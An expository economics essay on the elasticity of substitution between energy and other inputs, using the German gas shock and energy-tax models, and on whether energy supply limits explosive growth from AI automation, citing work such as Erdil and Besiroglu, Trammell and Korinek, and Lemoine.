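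In *Finite Resources and the World Economy*, Hassler and colleagues extended the theory to the world economy and asked why oil use rose for so long. In standard models with Cobb–Douglas production, use of a finite resource that costs nothing to extract falls from the first year. With σ = 0.02 and little capital at the start, oil use rises for 46 years and then declines, because the growing capital stock needs energy to run. Innovation concentrates on capital and labor at first, then shifts toward energy as oil becomes scarce. Hassler and colleagues also added a renewable source whose production requires a fixed factor such as land. Oil use then rises for fewer years, but energy's cost share follows a similar path.

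Känzig and Williamson estimate that energy price shocks account for about a third of the variation in energy-saving technology after eight years. Price shocks mattered most in the 1970s. In the 1990s and early 2000s, the larger part came from improvements that prices do not explain, while the US government was introducing efficiency programs such as Energy Star. Their method somewhat favors finding a large role for such improvements, because it defines an energy-saving technology shock as whatever explains the most variation after accounting for the other shocks. Even so, if much of the past growth in A_E would have happened anyway, scarcity may speed up innovation less than a simple reading of the 1970s suggests.

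The speed at which energy use adjusts to prices also matters. In the model in *Energy Efficiency and Directed Technical Change* (Casey 2017), each piece of equipment needs a fixed amount of energy once it is built. Economists call this a putty-clay model because the design can change only before construction. Higher energy prices lead firms to put more research into energy efficiency, but only new equipment benefits. Without new taxes, the model has the same long-run energy use as a Cobb–Douglas model, so comparing the two shows the effect of slow adjustment.

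Casey calculated the energy taxes needed to reduce US energy use by 2055 to 60 percent of its 2005 level. The taxes would have to make energy 136 percent more expensive than it would otherwise be in the Cobb–Douglas model, and 273 percent more expensive in the putty-clay model. Consumption would fall by 6.5 percent in the putty-clay model, more than three times the loss under Cobb–Douglas. If policymakers set taxes using the Cobb–Douglas model but the economy behaved like the putty-clay model, cumulative energy use over the next century would be 24 percent higher than they expected.

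These two price increases imply a rough elasticity. Under Cobb–Douglas, making energy 2.36 times as expensive divides its use by about 2.36. In Casey's model, the same reduction requires a price 3.73 times as high, which implies an elasticity of about 0.65. The calculation ignores the timing of the taxes and differences in output, and the match with Stern and Kander's estimate may well be a coincidence. But it illustrates how existing equipment can have a σ of zero while the economy, over several decades, responds as if σ were well above one half.

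Casey's simulations also suggest that efficiency gains on their own do little to reduce energy use. A one-off improvement saves energy at first, but it weakens the incentive to develop further improvements. Energy use later rises above what it would otherwise have been, which cancels the initial saving.

### The German gas shock as a test

The loss of Russian gas in 2022 is a check on the near-zero estimates from outside the US. Çakır Melek and Orak cite Moll and colleagues' work on Germany as evidence that substitution softens the effect of a large supply shock. The figures in the first section allow a rough calculation. Gas made up about 1 percent of German national expenditure, gas consumption fell by about 20 percent, and Bachmann and colleagues estimated the loss of output at no more than 1.9 percent.

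If gas is treated as the energy input in the CES function, with capital and labor unchanged, the results are:

| σ between gas and other inputs | Loss of output from 20 percent less gas |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 12 percent |
| 0.04 | 4.6 percent |
| 0.06 | 1.8 percent |
| 0.1 | 0.7 percent |

A loss of at most 1.9 percent implies a σ of at least about 0.06 within the first year. This is above the range that Hassler and colleagues estimated for the US. The difference matters at values this low because a σ of 0.02 would have meant a deep recession.

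The German figure is not fully comparable with the US estimates. German gas users could switch to oil or coal, which replaces gas without reducing energy use, and Germany could import energy-intensive goods such as chemicals. Both options make σ higher for gas in one country than for all energy worldwide. The German figure is also only a lower bound. Either way, substitution within a year is difficult, and the episode was too short to show how much easier it becomes over decades.

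## Energy limits in the debate on AI and explosive growth

Firms can build more machines but not more people. If AI systems and robots could do all human work, firms could use their output to build more AI workers, which would produce more output, and growth could accelerate. The energy objection is that the workers and machines need power, and if σ is below one, output cannot outgrow effective energy for long.

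Suppose output grows by 30 percent a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, and energy-saving technology improves by 2.5 percent a year, roughly the US rate after 1973. With σ near zero, energy supply has to grow by 1.30/1.025 − 1, or about 27 percent a year. It would double every three years and reach 11 times its present level in ten. If σ is higher but still below one, this requirement only arrives later.

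So the objection holds only if energy is hard to replace and its supply cannot grow anywhere near 27 percent a year. Most of the debate has been about supply.

### How much room energy supply has

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, review the arguments for and against such growth. Their main argument depends on the returns to accumulable inputs, meaning inputs that investment can increase. Returns are 1 if doubling all of these inputs doubles output. Part of the extra output pays for research, which makes all inputs more productive. They use a value of 0.32 for this research effect, based on US data on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Growth keeps accelerating if this value and the returns to accumulable inputs add up to more than 1, so the returns have to exceed about 0.68, the level at which doubling the inputs raises output by 60 percent.

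They then ask whether energy or land could push returns below that level. They put sunlight at 44,000 terawatts (TW) and energy consumption at 40 TW, so consumption could grow roughly a thousandfold. Only about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometers of habitable land is built up. They conclude that world output could grow at least a hundredfold even if resource use rose in proportion, and that these limits are unlikely to block explosive growth.

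Their consumption figure looks about double what it should be. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of online essays on maximum growth rates, puts world power use at 18 TW. Their sunlight figure may also be too low. Trammell and Korinek write that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the Earth's surface, which, at 18 TW of use, implies about 90,000 TW of sunlight. But nobody could collect all of it, and according to the 2026 series, solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 TW.

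| Upper limit on energy supply | Multiple of present use | Years to reach it at 27 percent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels on all land | 330 | 24 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu's figures | 1,100 | 29 |
| Their sunlight figure, with consumption of 18 TW | 2,400 | 33 |
| Trammell and Korinek's ratio | 5,000 | 36 |

The highest estimate of the limit is 15 times the lowest, but under it the economy would reach the limit only 12 years later. Even under the lowest estimate, output would be about 600 times its present level by the time the economy reached the limit. Sunlight therefore limits how long explosive growth could last, but has little effect on whether it could start.

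### Adding the elasticity

Erdil and Besiroglu assume that energy use rises in proportion to output when they estimate the room for growth. They do not use an elasticity of substitution for energy, and their threshold of 0.68 does not depend on energy. They leave open how far returns would fall if energy grew more slowly than everything else.

The CES function can fill that gap. With energy fixed, a 1 percent increase in V, the capital–labor composite, raises output by 1 percent minus energy's cost share of that 1 percent. With a cost share of 5 percent, returns to V start at 0.95. They fall below 0.68 when the share passes 32 percent, which happens at

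Y/Y0 = (0.32/θ)^(σ/(1−σ))

If effective energy is growing, the same formula gives the factor by which the ratio of output to effective energy can rise. The last column of the table assumes that output grows by 30 percent a year and effective energy by 5 percent.

| σ | Output when returns to V reach 0.68, with energy fixed | Time until then if effective energy grows by 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
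| 0.02 | 1.04 times | 2 months |
| 0.2 | 1.6 times | 2 years |
| 0.5 | 6.4 times | 9 years |
| 0.65 | 31 times | 16 years |

These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Erdil and Besiroglu. The near-zero US estimate and the Swedish estimate of about 0.65 are at opposite ends of the table, so the choice between them matters a great deal if energy supply grows slowly.

The threshold is only a rough guide, because it comes from a model in which returns stay constant, whereas in the CES function they keep falling. Crossing it would end the acceleration, but growth could stay high for some time. Erdil and Besiroglu also have a simpler model without research, in which output grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves at least a fifth of its output. That result assumes constant returns to labor and capital, so scarce energy would eventually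 undermine it too.

The value for research is also uncertain. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about 0.6, which corrects for the falling average ability of researchers as their numbers grow. AI developers could avoid that problem by copying their best system. The threshold would then be 0.4, and output at σ = 0.5 could grow 12-fold before crossing it. At σ = 0.02, the limit would rise only from 1.04-fold to 1.05-fold.

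### When the economy can build its own energy supply

The table assumes that energy grows slowly, as if it were a fixed factor like land. But power stations and solar panels are manufactured, and an economy with abundant robot labor could make more of them.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* begins by calculating how fast an economy could reproduce itself if robots and computers replaced all workers and no other technology improved. It uses US input–output tables, which record what each of 398 sectors buys from the others, and data on the equipment each sector needs and how fast it wears out. In the model, every sector uses its inputs in fixed proportions, so σ is zero. The calculation finds the mix of sectors that can grow fastest when the economy reinvests all of its output.

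The table converts the results to annual percentages. Each row adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Assumptions | Present operating hours | Round-the-clock staffing |
|---|---|---|
| Robots cost $30,000 each, with a central estimate for computing | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and energy need twice as much capital | 67% | 101% |
| Delays of 1 month for equipment and 6 months for structures | 57% | 80% |
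| Households consume part of output | 26% | 38% |

An economy that cannot replace any energy with other inputs could still grow explosively. If inputs are used in fixed proportions, energy equipment has to grow at the same rate as everything else, and the maximum growth rate depends on how long the whole system takes to reproduce itself. A low σ is an obstacle only if energy equipment takes longer to reproduce than other equipment.

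The fourth essay calculates a payback time for each sector, which is how long its capital takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers use. Growth cannot exceed one divided by this time. The payback time for electricity from present-day solar panels is 1.6 years, far longer than for steel or machine tools. This caps annual growth at about 90 percent, and the economy as a whole reaches about 62 percent. Energy is then the tightest constraint, but it still allows annual growth of 30 percent.

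The same essay describes much lighter panels, designed to last one year, that could generate as much energy in about ten days as it took to make them. This design is far more speculative. It needs solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale, and at 100 TW, less than six times present power use, it would take more cesium than known reserves contain. The essay suggests that designs without cesium should be possible.

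Even the less speculative rates are upper limits, and they apply to an economy in which machinery makes up 17 percent of output instead of 1 percent, and construction about 20 percent instead of 5. The series estimates that the shift to such an economy would take several years. Fossil fuels could not power this growth for long, since building the capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage lowers maximum growth under round-the-clock staffing from 120 to 57 percent, before accounting for delays and consumption. Four hours of storage would not last through the night, so the actual reduction would be larger. The last row of the table is already close to 30 percent, and further reductions of this kind could push growth below that threshold.

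*Climbing the Energy Ladder* (Lemoine 2025) studies when solar power can sustain growth in a model without technical progress. The central quantity is the energy return on energy invested, which is the energy the economy gains for each unit it uses to produce more. If energy is hard to replace in panel manufacturing and the panels yield too little, output per person declines. If they yield enough, output grows only as fast as population. Output per person can grow in only two cases, and both require energy to be productive enough at making more energy. Either the elasticity of substitution in panel manufacturing is above one, so energy can replace the other inputs, or robots make both the panels and more robots.

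The robot case is the closest to full automation. Lemoine points out that economic models of AI and robots generally leave out the energy needed to run them, and that a scarce energy input would tend to prevent sustained growth. Solar power can remove this obstacle if panels and robots can be used to make more of each other fast enough.

However, Lemoine's model does not imply explosive growth. In a simulation with easy substitution, output per person grows by 0.2 to 0.3 percent a year. People still do part of the final production, so output per person grows more slowly than energy per person. Its growth rate equals that of energy per person multiplied by energy's share of the combined cost of energy and labor. If energy makes up 5 percent of costs and labor 60 percent, even 27 percent annual growth in energy per person raises output per person by only 2 percent a year. Final production is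 also Cobb–Douglas, which makes energy easier to replace than in most estimates. The quantitative part of the paper is unfinished, so the paper's conditions are more useful than its growth rates.

### Fixed resources, prices and diminishing returns

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, tentatively estimate that the number of robots could at first double in about a year, and then faster as robots became cheaper to make. They guess that a shortage of resources would not prevent this. Past shortages never capped economic growth, because people used resources more efficiently, switched to other materials or improved their mining methods. The human body also shows that capable machines can be made from common elements such as carbon and oxygen. Energy would then be the ultimate limit on the number of robots, and they think energy use could increase 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

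A commenter on the forum LessWrong responded to *The Industrial Explosion* by arguing that robot factories need energy and raw materials, whose prices would soar as demand rose. Low elasticities of substitution support this prediction, but high prices also make it more profitable to build power plants, so the strength of the objection depends on how slowly supply responds.

The historical argument also has limits. World output has grown by perhaps four or five orders of magnitude in ten thousand years, which is some reason to think it could grow another tenfold, but much less reason to think it could grow another thousandfold.

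Trammell and Korinek agree that a fixed resource with σ below one would eventually halt growth, but they consider a hard limit unlikely in the foreseeable future. Natural resources receive less than 5 percent of income, and that share is not noticeably rising. They choose Cobb–Douglas as a middle course between a hard limit and no limit at all. After full automation, growth then settles at

growth of output = growth of technology ÷ resource share

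With a resource share of 5 percent, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, so technical progress of 1.5 percent a year is enough for 30 percent growth.

This result depends heavily on σ being exactly one. If σ were below one, the resource share would rise, and once it reached 32 percent, the same technical progress would support growth of only about 5 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, the share would reach that level after roughly a sixfold expansion.

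Other skeptics put little weight on energy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) quotes the historian Ian Morris, who doubts that the world has enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much. But the essay's own case rests on diminishing returns, limits to what people want to consume, and institutions that could not cope with such rapid change. It argues that growth would be unlikely to stay at 30 percent even with cheap fusion power.

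The essay's argument about research would nevertheless make energy more important. It predicts that, without a major breakthrough, the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu use for research will fall toward zero. The threshold for accelerating growth would then rise from 0.68 toward 1. With energy fixed, returns to V are only 0.95, so growth would stop accelerating once the threshold passed 0.95, even at today's small energy cost share.

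The model of AI automation, investment and growth that the research organization Epoch AI presents in *GATE* (2025) includes an elasticity that is easy to mistake for σ. It describes how far work on automated tasks can make up for a lack of work on the rest, and has nothing to do with energy. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the model's substitution parameter has a default value of −0.65. This parameter is an exponent like φ in the CES function and corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.61, and its resemblance to the Swedish estimate is a coincidence.

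In GATE's default simulations, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Potlogea and Ho added several obstacles, including uncertain investors and workers who cannot move to other tasks, and still found explosive growth around the point of full automation. The obstacles did not include an energy shortage, so the result is not evidence that one would be harmless.

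### Why delays in getting power do not settle the question

In the short run, a lack of power can stop a data center from operating, even though electricity is a small share of its costs. In the figures used for *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, and draws about 12 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity costs about $10,500. If the owner spreads the capital cost over four years, electricity is about 9 percent of the total. But if the grid connection arrives a year late, the server produces nothing that year, and buying more servers doesn't help.

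For a finished data center, σ is therefore close to zero, even though electricity is a small share of its cost. Paying four times the normal price for electricity would raise the total cost by 27 percent, but leaving the server idle would cost much more. Owners therefore have good reason to pay for their own generators or build where power is available.

A queue for grid connections reflects how quickly utilities can build lines and get permits, not how well the economy could replace energy over a decade or how fast it could expand supply with robot labor. But such delays can cause a lasting shortage when demand grows quickly. If energy demand grew by 27 percent a year, a two-year wait for new capacity would keep supply about 38 percent below demand, unless builders started well ahead of need.

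Rapid growth would also make long-run substitution happen sooner, because new equipment would soon outnumber old. If the capital stock grows by 30 percent a year, equipment more than five years old makes up at most 27 percent of it, compared with up to 86 percent at 3 percent growth. Firms could therefore adopt efficient designs across most of the economy within a few years, if those designs already existed.
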